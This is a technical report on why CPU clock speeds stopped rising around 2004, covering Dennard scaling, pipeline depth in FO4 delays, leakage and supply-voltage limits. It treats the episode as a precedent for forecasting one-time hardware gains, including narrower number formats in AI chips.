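# The end of rising CPU clock speeds as a precedent for hardware gains that can be made only once

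## What happened to clock speed, and what a one-time gain is

A processor's clock speed, or clock frequency, is the number of cycles it completes per second. Intel's 386 ran at 16 megahertz (16 million cycles per second) when it went on sale in 1985. At the end of 2004, Intel was selling a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 gigahertz, nearly 240 times the 386's clock speed. Growth then nearly stopped. The fastest desktop processor on sale in December 2026 peaks at 6.2 gigahertz, about 1.6 times the Pentium 4's speed. If the average growth rate from 1985 to 2004 had continued, clock speeds would now be around 2,000 gigahertz.

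Chips kept improving in other ways, as transistors shrank and manufacturers began to put several processor cores on each chip. But raising clock speeds, which had made computers faster for more than thirty years, stopped working within about two years. That makes the episode a useful precedent for judging whether a present source of hardware improvement is nearly used up. An obvious candidate is writing each number in fewer bits, which has produced part of the gain in AI chips. Engineers can halve 32 bits only five times before they reach one.

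### The clock, the switch and the heat

A processor works in steps paced by its clock, a regular electrical pulse. Within one cycle, signals pass through a chain of logic gates, small circuits that compute elementary functions such as AND and NOT. The result has to settle before the next pulse arrives, so the slowest chain on the chip sets the shortest usable cycle. A cycle lasts 62.5 nanoseconds at 16 megahertz and about 0.26 nanoseconds at 3.8 gigahertz. Engineers can shorten the cycle by making each gate faster or by putting fewer gates in the chain. For a given design, a faster clock means more work per second, but clock speed alone doesn't determine performance, because one design may do more per cycle than another.

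A processor's logic gates are made of transistors, which act as switches. The voltage on one terminal of a transistor controls whether current flows between two others. The transistor is on when that voltage is above a certain level, called the threshold voltage, and otherwise off, though a small leakage current still flows.

Flipping the switch costs energy. The output of a logic gate, meaning the wire and the transistors at the far end of it, behaves like a small capacitor. To signal a one, the circuit charges that capacitor to the supply voltage, and to signal a zero it drains it. Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, works out the loss: charging and draining a capacitance C at voltage V turns an energy of CV² into heat, half on the way up and half on the way down. Multiplying by how often this happens gives the dynamic power:

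P = α × C × V² × f

Here f is the clock frequency and α is the activity, the average number of these charge-and-drain events per clock cycle. Dynamic power is proportional to activity, capacitance, frequency and the square of voltage, so halving the frequency halves the power, but halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter. Leakage adds to this power, and Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, in *CPU DB*, their database of 790 processors, put it at around 30 percent of dynamic power in a well-optimised design.

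### Dennard's rules, and the same sum with the voltage fixed

Before 2004, engineers kept chips from overheating by lowering voltages as they shrank transistors, even though faster clocks use more power and each new generation packed more transistors into the same area. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) described how to do this in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. They divided every dimension, including the thickness of the insulating layer, by a factor k, divided every voltage by k, and multiplied by k the concentration of the impurities that give the silicon its electrical properties. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same at every corresponding point, and the charge carriers move as fast as before over a shorter distance.

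They tested this with a large step, k = 5, which takes the transistor's channel from about 5 micrometres to 1. They built devices with the old insulator thickness and with one five times thinner, and measured both. Once they rescaled the smaller device's currents and voltages by five, the two sets of curves nearly coincided. (Carriers moved about ten percent less freely in the more heavily doped silicon.)

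A normal manufacturing generation is a smaller step. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives a typical k of 1.4, which halves the area of a gate. The table shows the effects of one such step, first under Dennard's rules and then with the supply voltage unchanged.

| Quantity | Voltage shrinks too | At k = 1.4 | Voltage fixed | At k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
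| Supply voltage, V | 1/k | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Capacitance per gate, C | 1/k | 0.71 | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Clock frequency, f | k | 1.4 | k | 1.4 |
| Energy per switching event, CV² | 1/k³ | 0.36 | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Power per gate, CV²f | 1/k² | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates per unit of area | k² | 1.96 | k² | 1.96 |
| Power density | 1 | 1 | k² | 1.96 |

Under Dennard's scaling, a gate's area falls by a factor of k² and its insulator thickness by k, so its capacitance, which is proportional to area divided by thickness, falls by k. The time a gate needs to switch is the charge it has to move, CV, divided by the current. Voltage and current both fall by k and cancel, so the delay falls by k and the clock can run k times faster. The energy per switch, CV², falls by k³ because capacitance and voltage each fall by k. Since the gate can switch k times as often, its power falls by k². But k² as many gates now fit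 into the same area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same. Dennard and his co-authors concluded that designers could put many more circuits on a chip and leave the cooling problem "essentially unchanged".

With the voltage fixed, the two factors of 1/k that came from V² are gone, so the energy per switching event falls only by a factor of k. The faster clock cancels that saving, and each gate draws as much power as its larger predecessor did. Since twice as many gates fit in the same area, power density grows by k², roughly doubling every generation. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) reach the same result in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, with a fourfold increase in two generations. Over five generations, the increase would be about 29-fold.

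The k² growth in power density assumes that clock speed rises by k per generation. In the textbook model that Kogge tabulates, a smaller transistor at full voltage passes more current, which lets the clock rise by k² and makes power density grow by k³, or 2.7 times per generation. The 2006 paper assumes k because the stronger electric field also makes the carriers less mobile, and because stray resistance and capacitance slow the circuit. Even at a fixed voltage and a fixed frequency, power density still grows by k if designers fill the freed area with gates that switch just as often. To hold it level, they would have to slow the clock by a factor of k in every generation.

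Real chips followed neither column exactly. Through the late 1980s and early 1990s, manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts so that new chips would work with existing ones. Danowitz and his co-authors find that the voltage then fell roughly with the square root of feature size, more slowly than Dennard's rules require. From about the 130-nanometre generation it hardly fell at all, because a lower threshold voltage would have let too much current leak. By their figures, dimensions shrank by a factor of 16 from the 386 to the Pentium 4, so 256 times as many gates fitted into the same area, each with a sixteenth of the capacitance. Voltage fell fourfold, which divides power by 16, and frequency rose 200-fold. Together, these changes alone would have raised power density 200-fold. The observed increase through 2005 was about 32-fold, because designers had found savings such as clock gating,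 which stops the clock in idle parts of the chip.

Even a 32-fold increase meant removing far more heat from each square millimetre. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives power as the main reason clock growth slowed.

### The record

Most of the dates below come from Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide*. For older chips, the guide lists speeds introduced years later under the original launch date. It lists the 33-megahertz 386 under October 1985, for example, but the *History of the Intel Microprocessors* gives a launch speed of 16 megahertz and dates the 33-megahertz version to April 1989. Intel's guide lists the 3.8-gigahertz Pentium 4 under February 2005, later than the usual date of November 2004.

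| Date | Processor | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | 386 DX | 16 MHz |
| April 1989 | 386 DX | 33 MHz |
| August 1992 | DX2 (486 family) | 66 MHz |
| November 1995 | Pentium Pro | 200 MHz |
| May 1997 | Pentium II | 300 MHz |
| March 2000 | Pentium III | 1 GHz |
| August 2001 | Pentium 4 | 2 GHz |
| November 2002 | Pentium 4 | 3.06 GHz |
| Late 2004 | Pentium 4 570 | 3.8 GHz |
| July 2006 | Core 2 Extreme X6800 | 2.93 GHz |
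| January 2023 | Core i9-13900KS | 6.0 GHz (peak) |
| March 2024 | Core i9-14900KS | 6.2 GHz (peak) |

Clock speeds grew fastest shortly before they stopped rising. The top speed in this series rose by about 23 percent a year between 1985 and 1992, and by about 47 percent a year between November 1995 and November 2002. A curve fitted in late 2002 would have shown no sign of a slowdown. Over the next two years growth dropped to about 11 percent a year, and then the top speed fell. Intel's new flagship of 2006 ran almost a quarter slower than the Pentium 4, and nothing in the guide for 2008 exceeds 3.2 gigahertz.

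Authors date the stall differently. Danowitz and his co-authors, whose database covers 17 manufacturers, say frequencies have stagnated since 2000. Kogge dates the stall to 2004, while Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* dates it to 2007. The table supports 2004 for Intel's desktop chips and shows the slowdown beginning in late 2002.

The last two rows don't measure quite the same thing as the rest. The Pentium 4 had one core, and 3.8 gigahertz was its rated speed. The 6.2 gigahertz that Intel (2024) advertises for the i9-14900KS is a "max turbo" frequency, a peak the chip reaches when temperature and power allow. According to HotHardware's *Intel Core i9-14900KS Review*, only a couple of the chip's 24 cores reach it. This restriction follows from the power equation. A higher frequency generally requires a higher voltage too, so power rises much faster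 than speed, and a chip can handle the extra power more easily on two cores than on 24. The sustained gain since 2004, with every core under load, is smaller than 1.6-fold.

The 2024 peak appears to stand. AMD's desktop chips have topped out at 5.7 gigahertz since 2022, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz*, published on 2 December 2026. The rumour in that headline is disputed, and the Zen 6 chips are not yet on sale. Intel's next desktop flagship, also not yet on sale, is rumoured to peak at 5.5 gigahertz. Whichever rumours are correct, the difference is a few hundred megahertz.

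### Levers and floors

A lever, in this report, is one identifiable source of performance gain, such as a faster transistor, a shorter chain of gates per cycle, or a narrower number format. Some levers have a floor, a value past which engineers can't usefully push them. The remaining gain is the improvement still available between the present value and the floor, and is best expressed as a ratio.

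Supply voltage is an example of a one-time gain. Switching energy scales with the square of voltage, so if chips start at 5 volts and cannot go below 1 volt, lowering the voltage can cut switching energy by at most a factor of 5² = 25, however long the reduction takes. By the 90-nanometre generation, high-performance chips ran at about 1 to 1.2 volts. Going from 5 volts to 1.2 had already cut switching energy by a factor of about 17, so the remaining gain was a factor of 1.2², or 1.44.

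A floor of this sort is usually set by a trade-off rather than a hard physical limit. According to Dennard, Cai and Kumar, lowering supply and threshold voltages further in the generation after 90 nanometres would have raised total power at the same speed, because of leakage. They also model circuits running at 0.6 volts, which work but are much slower. The floor is therefore higher for a chip that has to be fast, and anyone who quotes a floor should say what they are holding constant.

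A one-time gain comes from a change that can go only so far, so its total is bounded, however long it takes to collect. One example is the move in the 1980s from nMOS, an older circuit style, to CMOS, in which gates draw substantial current only while switching. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues estimate in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that a CMOS processor ran at roughly a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS one. That saving let manufacturers stay at 5 volts for four generations of shrinking, but it could not be repeated once chips had moved to CMOS. Tolerating more heat was also a one-time gain. Designers could let power density rise 32-fold because early chips ran cool, but once the chips were hot, there was no room left to raise it further.

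A hardware gain is repeatable if making it once leaves room to make it again. Engineers shrank transistors many times, for example, and Danowitz and his co-authors calculate that transistor area fell by a factor of almost 4,000 in the 25 years after the 386. Shrinking has a limit too, since transistors are made of atoms, so whether a gain counts as repeatable depends on the period being forecast. It counts if its limit is too far off to matter in those years. A gain that was repeatable for a forecaster in 1985 may not be for one today.

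You can't tell from a growth rate whether the gains behind it are repeatable. Horowitz et al. report that clock frequency roughly doubled per generation. Dennard's rules account for a factor of 1.4, so something else contributed another factor of 1.43. Suppose the 1.4 is repeatable and the 1.43 comes from a one-time source that is about to run out. The record up to that point is 2, 4, 8, 16, which is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and it would be the same line if both factors were repeatable. A forecaster who extends it five generations predicts a 32-fold gain. With only the repeatable factor left, the actual gain is 1.4 to the fifth power, or about 5.4, so the forecast is too high by a factor of about six.

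The length of a trend doesn't show how much longer it can last, and a fast trend can mislead because it uses up a limited gain sooner. If a fourfold gain remains and the industry achieves a doubling every two years, the gain will run out in four years, whether the trend is five years old or thirty. At a doubling every year, it will run out in two. Much of the rise in clock speed came from something other than faster gates. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that if designers had raised frequency only as fast as gates sped up, processors would have been running at about 500 megahertz four decades after the first microprocessor.

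## Splitting clock growth into its sources and finding the limit of each

If faster gates alone would have produced 500 megahertz, the rest of the increase in clock speed came from putting fewer gates between one clock pulse and the next. To separate these two sources, engineers usually measure time in FO4 delays (short for "fan-out of four"), a unit that shrinks along with the transistors. One FO4 delay is the time an inverter takes to drive four copies of itself. An inverter is the simplest logic gate, which turns a one into a zero and a zero into a one. A manufacturing process that speeds up the inverter speeds up other gates by about the same proportion, so a circuit that takes 20 FO4 delays in one process takes about 20 in the next, though each delay lasts fewer picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

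The length of a clock cycle is then a product:

clock period = FO4 delays per cycle × length of one FO4 delay

Processor designers reduce the number of delays per cycle, while process engineers shorten each delay. In *Increasing Processor Performance by Implementing Deeper Pipelines*, Intel processor architects Sprangle and Carmean put one FO4 delay at about 25 picoseconds in a 180-nanometre process. Intel's 2-gigahertz chip of the time had a cycle of 500 picoseconds, or 20 FO4 delays.

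### Where the doubling came from

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS, 2001), the industry's shared forecast and targets, splits the doubling of clock frequency with each process generation into a factor of about 1.4 from faster transistors and another 1.4 from less logic per cycle. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), by the chair of the group that wrote the roadmap's design chapter, gives the same split under the heading "Speed knob running out".

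The factor of 1.4 for logic per cycle is a long-run average, and the most recent step was smaller. The ITRS lists 32 FO4 delays per cycle at the 180-nanometre generation and 26 at 130 nanometres, a reduction by a factor of 1.23.

Designers cut the logic per cycle mainly by deepening the pipeline. A processor handles each instruction in stages, such as fetching it, decoding it, computing the result and storing it. Latches, small storage circuits between the stages, hold the intermediate results so each stage can work on a different instruction at the same time. If designers divide the same work into more stages, each stage contains less logic and the clock can run faster. According to Danowitz and colleagues, the 386 had a two-stage pipeline and the Pentium 4 of 2004 had more than 30 stages. Designers also made the logic itself faster, for example with adders that work on more of the sum in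 parallel.

Not everyone agrees that the longer pipelines mattered much. TU Wien's *CPU clock speed* compares the fastest chip from each process with the fastest from the one before, and finds that the effect of longer pipelines "does not appear to be very pronounced". At least one generation is hard to reconcile with that finding. Intel made both the 1-gigahertz Pentium III and the 2-gigahertz Pentium 4 in a 180-nanometre process, so little of the difference in clock speed came from a new generation of transistors.

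### Turning factors into shares

Growth factors multiply, so it is hard to say how much of the growth each one caused. Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues traced seven generations of Intel processors over twelve years in *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*. Clock frequency rose about 60-fold, from 33 megahertz to 2 gigahertz. Faster gates contributed a factor of 8, and a reduction from 84 to 12 FO4 delays per cycle contributed a factor of 7. Multiplying these gives 56, which matches the total after rounding. Adding them to get 15 is meaningless, so we can't say that faster gates caused 8/15 of the growth.

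Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln 56 = ln 8 + ln 7, or 4.03 = 2.08 + 1.95

Each source's share of the growth is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total factor. Faster gates account for 2.08/4.03, or 52 percent, and shorter stages for 48 percent. The shares are the same in any logarithm base. In the roadmap's split, both factors are 1.4, so each accounts for half.

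A share calculated this way is a share of the growth rate, so it can be used in a forecast. Clock speeds rose 56-fold over twelve years, or 40 percent a year. Faster gates contributed an 8-fold rise, which alone would be 19 percent a year, and shorter stages contributed a 7-fold rise, which alone would be 18 percent. Once designers can't shorten the stages any further, growth should fall from 40 percent a year to about 19, provided that gates keep improving at their old pace. Hrishikesh and colleagues expected 12 to 20 percent a year from that point.

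The choice of FO4 conversion hardly affects these shares, because a constant error in the unit cancels out when you divide one chip's count by another's. It matters a great deal when you measure the distance to a floor and take the present value from one source and the floor from another. Hrishikesh and his co-authors estimated the FO4 delay as 360 picoseconds times the length of the transistor's gate in micrometres. At 180 nanometres this gives 65 picoseconds, while Sprangle and Carmean use 25. A 500-picosecond cycle therefore holds fewer than 8 FO4 delays by the first conversion and 20 by the second. The same disagreement explains why the academic paper counts 12 delays per cycle at 130 nanometres and the roadmap counts 26. Hrishikesh and his co-authors warn that their rule may fit highly tuned processes badly, such as Intel's at 130 nanometres.

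### How short a cycle can get

Part of each clock cycle is unavailable for logic. A latch needs time to capture its input, the clock pulse reaches different parts of the chip at slightly different moments (skew), and the interval between pulses varies a little (jitter). Hrishikesh and his co-authors measured the latch delay in a circuit simulation by moving the data signal closer to the clock edge until the latch failed to hold it, which gave 1.0 FO4. They took 0.3 FO4 for skew and 0.5 FO4 for jitter from an earlier study. The total overhead is 1.8 FO4 per stage, however little logic the stage contains.

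Because the overhead stays fixed, each halving of the logic brings a smaller gain. A stage with 16 FO4 of useful logic has a cycle of 17.8 FO4. Cutting the logic to 8 FO4 shortens the cycle to 9.8, which raises the frequency by a factor of 1.82. The next two halvings raise it by factors of 1.69 and 1.53. In Sprangle and Carmean's model the overhead is 90 picoseconds per stage, so even a pipeline with no logic in its stages could not exceed 11.1 gigahertz.

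According to the ITRS, circuits can't generate a well-formed clock pulse with a period below 6 to 8 FO4 delays. The clock signal crosses the chip through a series of gates, and each gate's output needs time to rise and fall fully. If the next edge comes too soon, the output reverses before it reaches full voltage, and the pulse degrades as it travels.

The roadmap's practical limit is higher, at around 14 to 16 FO4 delays, because of the time a processor needs to add two 64-bit numbers or read its nearest cache (a small, fast memory on the chip). Designers can spread an addition over several cycles, but an instruction that needs the sum then has to wait for it. Real World Tech's *Revisiting the FO4 Metric* points out that the number of computations per second could in theory keep rising until each stage is one gate deep. Real programs fall short because their instructions depend on one another.

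Branches cause another kind of delay. A branch is an instruction that determines which instruction comes next, and a pipelined processor has to predict the outcome to keep its stages full. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work it began after the branch and restarts from the correct instruction. A longer pipeline loses more cycles to each wrong prediction. So although a deeper pipeline allows more cycles per second, the processor completes fewer instructions per cycle, and beyond some depth the loss outweighs the gain.

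### The best depth for speed and the best depth for power

In 2002, several groups tried to locate that point. Hrishikesh and his colleagues simulated a processor similar to the Alpha 21264, a high-performance chip of the period, on 18 standard benchmark programs, skipping the first 500 million instructions of each and simulating the next 500 million. They varied the useful logic per stage from 2 to 16 FO4 delays, recalculating each time how many cycles every part of the processor would need. An integer addition, which takes one cycle on the real Alpha, takes three with 6 FO4 of logic per stage and nine with 2.

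Integer programs ran fastest with 6 FO4 of useful logic per cycle, or 7.8 FO4 including overhead. Programs that process large arrays of numbers ran fastest at 4 FO4, because they contain many independent operations. The integer optimum stayed at 6 FO4 when the researchers varied the overhead from 1 to 5 FO4, and the overall optimum stayed at 6 FO4 when they resized the caches and other structures to suit each clock speed. But the gains near the optimum were small. In a simpler version of the machine that runs instructions in order, cutting the logic from 10 to 6 FO4 raised the frequency by 50 percent but performance by only about 9 percent.

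The paper concludes that deeper pipelines could add at most another factor of two. Its figures suggest a smaller gain in clock speed, since shortening the clock cycle from 12 FO4 delays to 7.8 gains a factor of 1.5. The simulations assume that designers can divide every part of the processor into as many stages as they like. The paper reports that this would be hard for the circuit that picks which instructions to run next, and presents a new design for that circuit to show that it could be done.

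Sprangle and Carmean argued for much deeper pipelines. They ran 91 benchmarks on a simulated 2-gigahertz chip resembling the Pentium 4, with a 20-stage pipeline, and measured how much performance fell when one part of the processor took one cycle longer. An extra cycle in the arithmetic unit reduced performance by 4.76 percent, one in the nearest cache by 2.04 percent, one in the larger cache by 0.54 percent, and one in the path that recovers from a wrong branch guess by 0.45 percent.

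Their model combines these losses. Each of the 20 stages has 500 − 90 = 410 picoseconds of useful time, so the whole path contains 8,200 picoseconds of work. Spread over 52 stages, that is 158 picoseconds each, and adding back the 90 picoseconds of overhead gives a cycle of about 248 picoseconds, or twice the original frequency. Branch recovery takes 32 cycles longer, which at 0.45 percent per cycle reduces instructions per cycle by 13 percent, the largest of the four losses. Multiplied together, the four losses leave the processor completing 72 percent as many instructions per cycle, so doubling the clock improves performance by about 45 percent.

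The abstract gives a performance gain of 35 to 90 percent, but that range includes the benefit of much larger caches. The deeper pipeline alone contributes 30 to 45 percent. The paper has only one sentence on power, which states that both deeper pipelines and wider machines will increase it, but not by how much. In a rough calculation that holds voltage and activity per cycle constant, doubling the frequency doubles the switching power. If performance rises by only 45 percent, each instruction uses nearly 1.4 times as much energy, not counting the energy used by the added latches.

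*Optimizing Pipelines for Power and Performance*, by Srinivasan, Brooks and colleagues at IBM, added power to the calculation. They used circuit-level power measurements from a then-current PowerPC processor to derive more than 400 equations covering over 60 parts of the chip. Their simulated machine ran 21 benchmark programs and a trace of TPC-C, a test that imitates business transactions. They started from a design with 19 FO4 delays per cycle and scaled its power as they changed the pipeline depth.

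In the starting design, latches, clock wiring and other circuits that draw power whether or not the data changes used 70 percent of the dynamic power. A deeper pipeline needs more latches and clocks each of them more often, so dynamic power grows faster than the square of the frequency. Some circuits need especially many extra latches when they are divided into more stages. A floating-point unit at 10 FO4 per cycle needs nearly three times as many latches as one at 19, because designers have to split the multiplier at a point where it is carrying many partial results.

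The IBM team compared designs by performance cubed divided by power. Since frequency is roughly proportional to voltage, raising the voltage increases dynamic power with the cube of speed. The ratio therefore stays about the same when only the voltage changes, and it moves only when the design becomes more or less efficient.

The design was fastest with a cycle of 10 FO4 delays, and any cycle from 8 to 15 came within 5 percent of that speed. Performance cubed per watt was highest at 18 FO4 and half as high at 10. If the 10-FO4 design is 10 percent faster than the 18-FO4 one, it therefore draws 2 × 1.1³, or about 2.7, times as much power.

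| Study | What it optimises | Best cycle, in FO4 delays |
|---|---|---|
| Hrishikesh and colleagues | Speed, integer programs | 7.8 |
| Sprangle and Carmean | Speed | 9.9 |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Speed | 10 |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Speed³ per watt | 18 |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Speed³ per watt, TPC-C | 25–28 |

The figure of 9.9 is IBM's conversion of Intel's 52-stage result. The speed-only optima agree fairly well, given that the teams modelled different processors and used different conversions. The IBM recommendation differs from them mostly because IBM took power into account. Srinivasan and colleagues also varied their main assumptions, including the share of power in the latches, the type of latch and the amount of leakage, and none of them changed the result much. The kind of program mattered more, as the TPC-C figure shows.

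### Why the supply voltage stopped falling

A gate switches by moving a charge CV, and the current that moves it depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage. Suppose the supply falls from 1.2 to 0.6 volts while the threshold stays at 0.3. The charge halves, but the excess voltage falls by a factor of three, from 0.9 to 0.3 volts. Even if current is only proportional to the excess, the gate takes 1.5 times as long to switch. To lower the supply without losing speed, engineers have to lower the threshold as well, and leakage limits how far they can lower it.

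An off transistor holds back electrons with an energy barrier. Heat gives some electrons much more energy than others, so a few always get across. Their number falls by a factor of e each time the barrier rises by kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Dividing kT by the charge of an electron, q, gives the thermal voltage, which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature and 32 at 100°C. It depends on the temperature and two constants of nature, but not on the size of the transistor.

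Leakage current therefore follows this rule:

leakage ∝ 10^(−Vth/S), with S = n × (kT/q) × ln 10

Vth is the threshold voltage, and S is the cut in threshold that raises leakage tenfold. The factor n describes how well the gate controls the barrier. With perfect control, n is 1 and S is 60 millivolts at room temperature. Real gates have less control, so n is higher. An n of 1.35 gives an S of 80 millivolts at room temperature and 100 at 100°C, which is the range suggested in the literature. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that raising the threshold by about 160 millivolts cuts leakage a hundredfold, or 80 millivolts per factor of ten. Dennard and colleagues (2006) equate a tenfold spread in leakage with about 100 millivolts of threshold voltage at high operating temperature.

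The device table in Kahng's presentation lists the voltages that continued scaling would have required. Under the roadmap, the supply voltage of high-performance chips was to fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007, and the threshold voltage from 0.19 to 0.05. This 140-millivolt cut in the threshold would raise leakage by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 1 microampere per micrometre of transistor width.

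Suppose that a chip uses 100 watts for switching, and keep its clock and total transistor width the same. Lowering the supply multiplies switching power by (0.7/1.2)² = 0.34. Leakage power is current times voltage, so it grows by a factor of 100 × 0.7/1.2 = 58. Whether the change saves power depends on how much the chip was leaking to begin with:

| Leakage before | Total before | Switching after | Leakage after | Total after |
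|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 W | 100.1 W | 34 W | 5.8 W | 40 W |
| 1 W | 101 W | 34 W | 58 W | 92 W |
| 10 W | 110 W | 34 W | 583 W | 617 W |

The lower voltages save 60 percent of the power at 0.1 watts of leakage, but make the total more than five times larger at 10 watts. For decades chips were like the top row, and engineers could treat leakage as negligible. Each reduction in threshold voltage brought chips closer to the bottom row, but no one could have seen this from the record of clock speeds.

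Considering a much smaller step shows where to stop lowering the threshold. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that a threshold 50 percent higher needs a supply roughly 40 percent higher to keep the same speed. If that 50 percent is 160 millivolts and the supply is 1 volt, each millivolt of threshold requires about 2.5 millivolts of supply. Lowering the threshold by 10 millivolts then lets the supply fall by 25, which saves about 5 percent of the switching power but raises leakage power by 23 to 30 percent, depending on S. The step therefore reduces total power only while leakage is less than about a fifth of switching power.

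This rough estimate is slightly below the 30 percent optimum that Horowitz and his co-authors cite. They add that the exact value hardly matters, because total energy changes by less than 10 percent when leakage is anywhere between 20 and 100 percent of active power. They think designers of fast chips deliberately accepted the large rise in leakage to reduce total energy.

Past that point, lowering the threshold wastes power, and lowering the supply voltage alone slows the chip. Manufacturing variation makes this worse. Dennard and his co-authors put the variation in leakage between chips at tenfold, so manufacturers have to set the threshold about 100 millivolts higher to limit leakage in the worst chips. In their model, a chip that didn't need this margin could run at the same speed on half the energy per operation.

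### Thin insulators and hot chips

Dennard's rules also require a thinner insulating layer under the gate. By 2001 its effective thickness was about 2 nanometres in high-performance chips, thin enough for electrons to tunnel through, and the tunnelling current grows rapidly as the layer gets thinner. In 2006, Dennard and his co-authors wrote that thinning had ended unless the industry could adopt an insulator with a higher dielectric constant, which gives the gate the same control at a greater thickness. Intel introduced such a material in 2007. This removed one obstacle but did not change kT/q, so it couldn't restart the fall in threshold voltage.

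The remaining way to run chips faster was to let them get hotter. The ITRS estimated that cost-effective packages with forced-air cooling would reach 50 watts per square centimetre by the end of the roadmap, in 2016. Each generation had lowered voltage only to 0.85 times its previous value while doubling frequency. With twice the gates per unit of area and 0.7 times the capacitance in each, power density at those rates roughly doubles every generation (2 × 0.7 × 0.85² × 2 ≈ 2). The ITRS calculated that microprocessors built with existing techniques would draw more than 20 times the package's power limit.

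### Physical floors and economic floors

These limits are either physical or economic. A physical floor is the point beyond which a circuit no longer works. A clock period of 6 to 8 FO4 delays is close to a physical floor, because the clock pulse breaks down at shorter periods. An economic floor is the point beyond which the circuit still works, but the extra speed costs more than it is worth or more than it would cost to get the same speed in another way.

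Voltage scaling ended at around 1 volt for economic reasons. Horowitz and his co-authors describe circuits that run with the supply below the threshold voltage and use half the energy per operation of an efficient low-voltage machine, but are 100 to 1,000 times slower. Memory cells stop working reliably before the voltage gets that low, because small random differences between transistors make them unstable. The cooling limit was also economic. Dennard and his co-authors mention liquid cooling through tiny grooves in the back of the chip, and consider running chips cold, which would reduce kT/q. Both were technically possible but would have made every computer more expensive.

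Horowitz and his co-authors give a rule for finding an economic floor. In an efficient design, a little extra speed takes the same amount of energy however the designer gets it. Suppose that another 1 percent of speed takes 5 percent more power through a deeper pipeline, but only 3 percent more through a higher supply voltage. The designer can make the pipeline slightly shallower, giving up 1 percent of speed and saving 5 percent of the power. Raising the voltage then restores the speed for 3 percent more power, so the chip is as fast as before but uses about 2 percent less power. The designer can keep saving power this way until both methods require the same extra power for the same gain in speed.

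The IBM team's figure of 18 FO4 comes from applying this rule to pipelines. Performance cubed per watt peaks where 1 percent more speed requires 3 percent more power. Raising the voltage to gain 1 percent in speed also requires 3 percent more power, if power grows with the cube of speed. At a cycle of 18 FO4 delays, shortening the cycle therefore takes as much extra power as raising the voltage for the same gain in speed.

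The cube rule is an approximation. Naffziger's *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World* lists the operating points of an AMD processor that drew about 55 watts at 1.8 gigahertz and about 95 at 2.6. In that range, each 1 percent increase in speed took only about 1.5 percent more power. If raising the voltage adds speed for less power than the cube rule assumes, designers should stop deepening the pipeline earlier. When the measure is performance squared per watt rather than cubed, the IBM optimum moves from 18 to 23 FO4 delays per stage.

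The price of speed also depends heavily on where a chip already stands. Horowitz and his co-authors calculated the best threshold voltage for a 90-nanometre inverter at several supply voltages, and the energy that a small further gain in performance would cost at each. Only the ratios in the last column matter here:

| Supply voltage | Best threshold | Marginal energy cost of speed |
|---|---|---|
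| 0.55 V | 0.321 V | 0.031 |
| 0.70 V | 0.189 V | 0.194 |
| 0.85 V | 0.183 V | 0.763 |
| 1.00 V | 0.182 V | 1.88 |

Gaining the same extra speed takes about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts. A technique that uses far too much energy for a phone chip can therefore be worthwhile in a desktop processor, while one that saves energy by giving up speed can suit the phone but not the desktop. Unlike a physical floor, an economic floor can move when a chip's use or power budget changes.

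Because designers trade the sources of clock growth against one another, the sources tend to become harder to exploit at the same time. When supply voltage stopped falling, any increase in clock speed had to fit into a power budget that no longer grew, and deep pipelines became much less attractive even though pipelining itself had not changed. A forecaster who studied pipeline depth and supply voltage separately, and assumed that one would carry on if the other stopped, would have missed this dependence.

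The estimate of how much frequency could still be gained by putting less logic in each cycle depends on the choice of floor. If Intel's and IBM's units are comparable, the Intel chip with 20 FO4 delays per cycle could have raised its frequency by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 before reaching the shortest workable clock pulse, by a factor of 2 before reaching the optimum for speed alone, and by a factor of 1.1 before reaching the optimum that takes power into account.

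Chips reached the economic floor first, and some went below it before designers returned to shallower pipelines. Naffziger's 2006 presentation describes the industry moving from "hyper-pipelining" to more moderate pipeline depths, with roughly twice the power efficiency. Danowitz and his co-authors find the same reversal in their database and attribute it to power. Gates kept getting faster after 2004, but designers used much of the improvement to do more work in each cycle, and clock frequencies took years to return to their earlier peak.

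## Telling real warnings from false alarms before 2004

Engineers had published most of the physics behind the stall in clock speeds long before 2004. They had also warned of limits that the industry later overcame, so a forecaster at the time had to judge which limits would hold.

### Early warnings that were hard to date

Dennard and his co-authors noted the main exception to their scaling rules in the same 1974 paper that set them out. Below the threshold voltage, transistors did not behave as the rules required. Cutting the current tenfold took the same voltage reduction in the small device as in the large one. They thought this mattered most for dynamic memory chips, which store each bit as a small charge that a leaky transistor drains.

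A forecaster could have calculated a minimum threshold voltage from this, but only by guessing how much leakage a chip could tolerate. Each tenfold cut in current takes 80 to 100 millivolts, so keeping the off current 10,000 times below the current at threshold requires a threshold of 320 to 400 millivolts. Designers of fast chips later tolerated much more leakage. The roadmap lists a threshold of 190 millivolts for 2001, which implies roughly 40 to 130 times as much. The physics also gave no date for the limit. A forecaster who predicted an early stall in 1974 would have been wrong, because clock speeds kept rising for thirty years.

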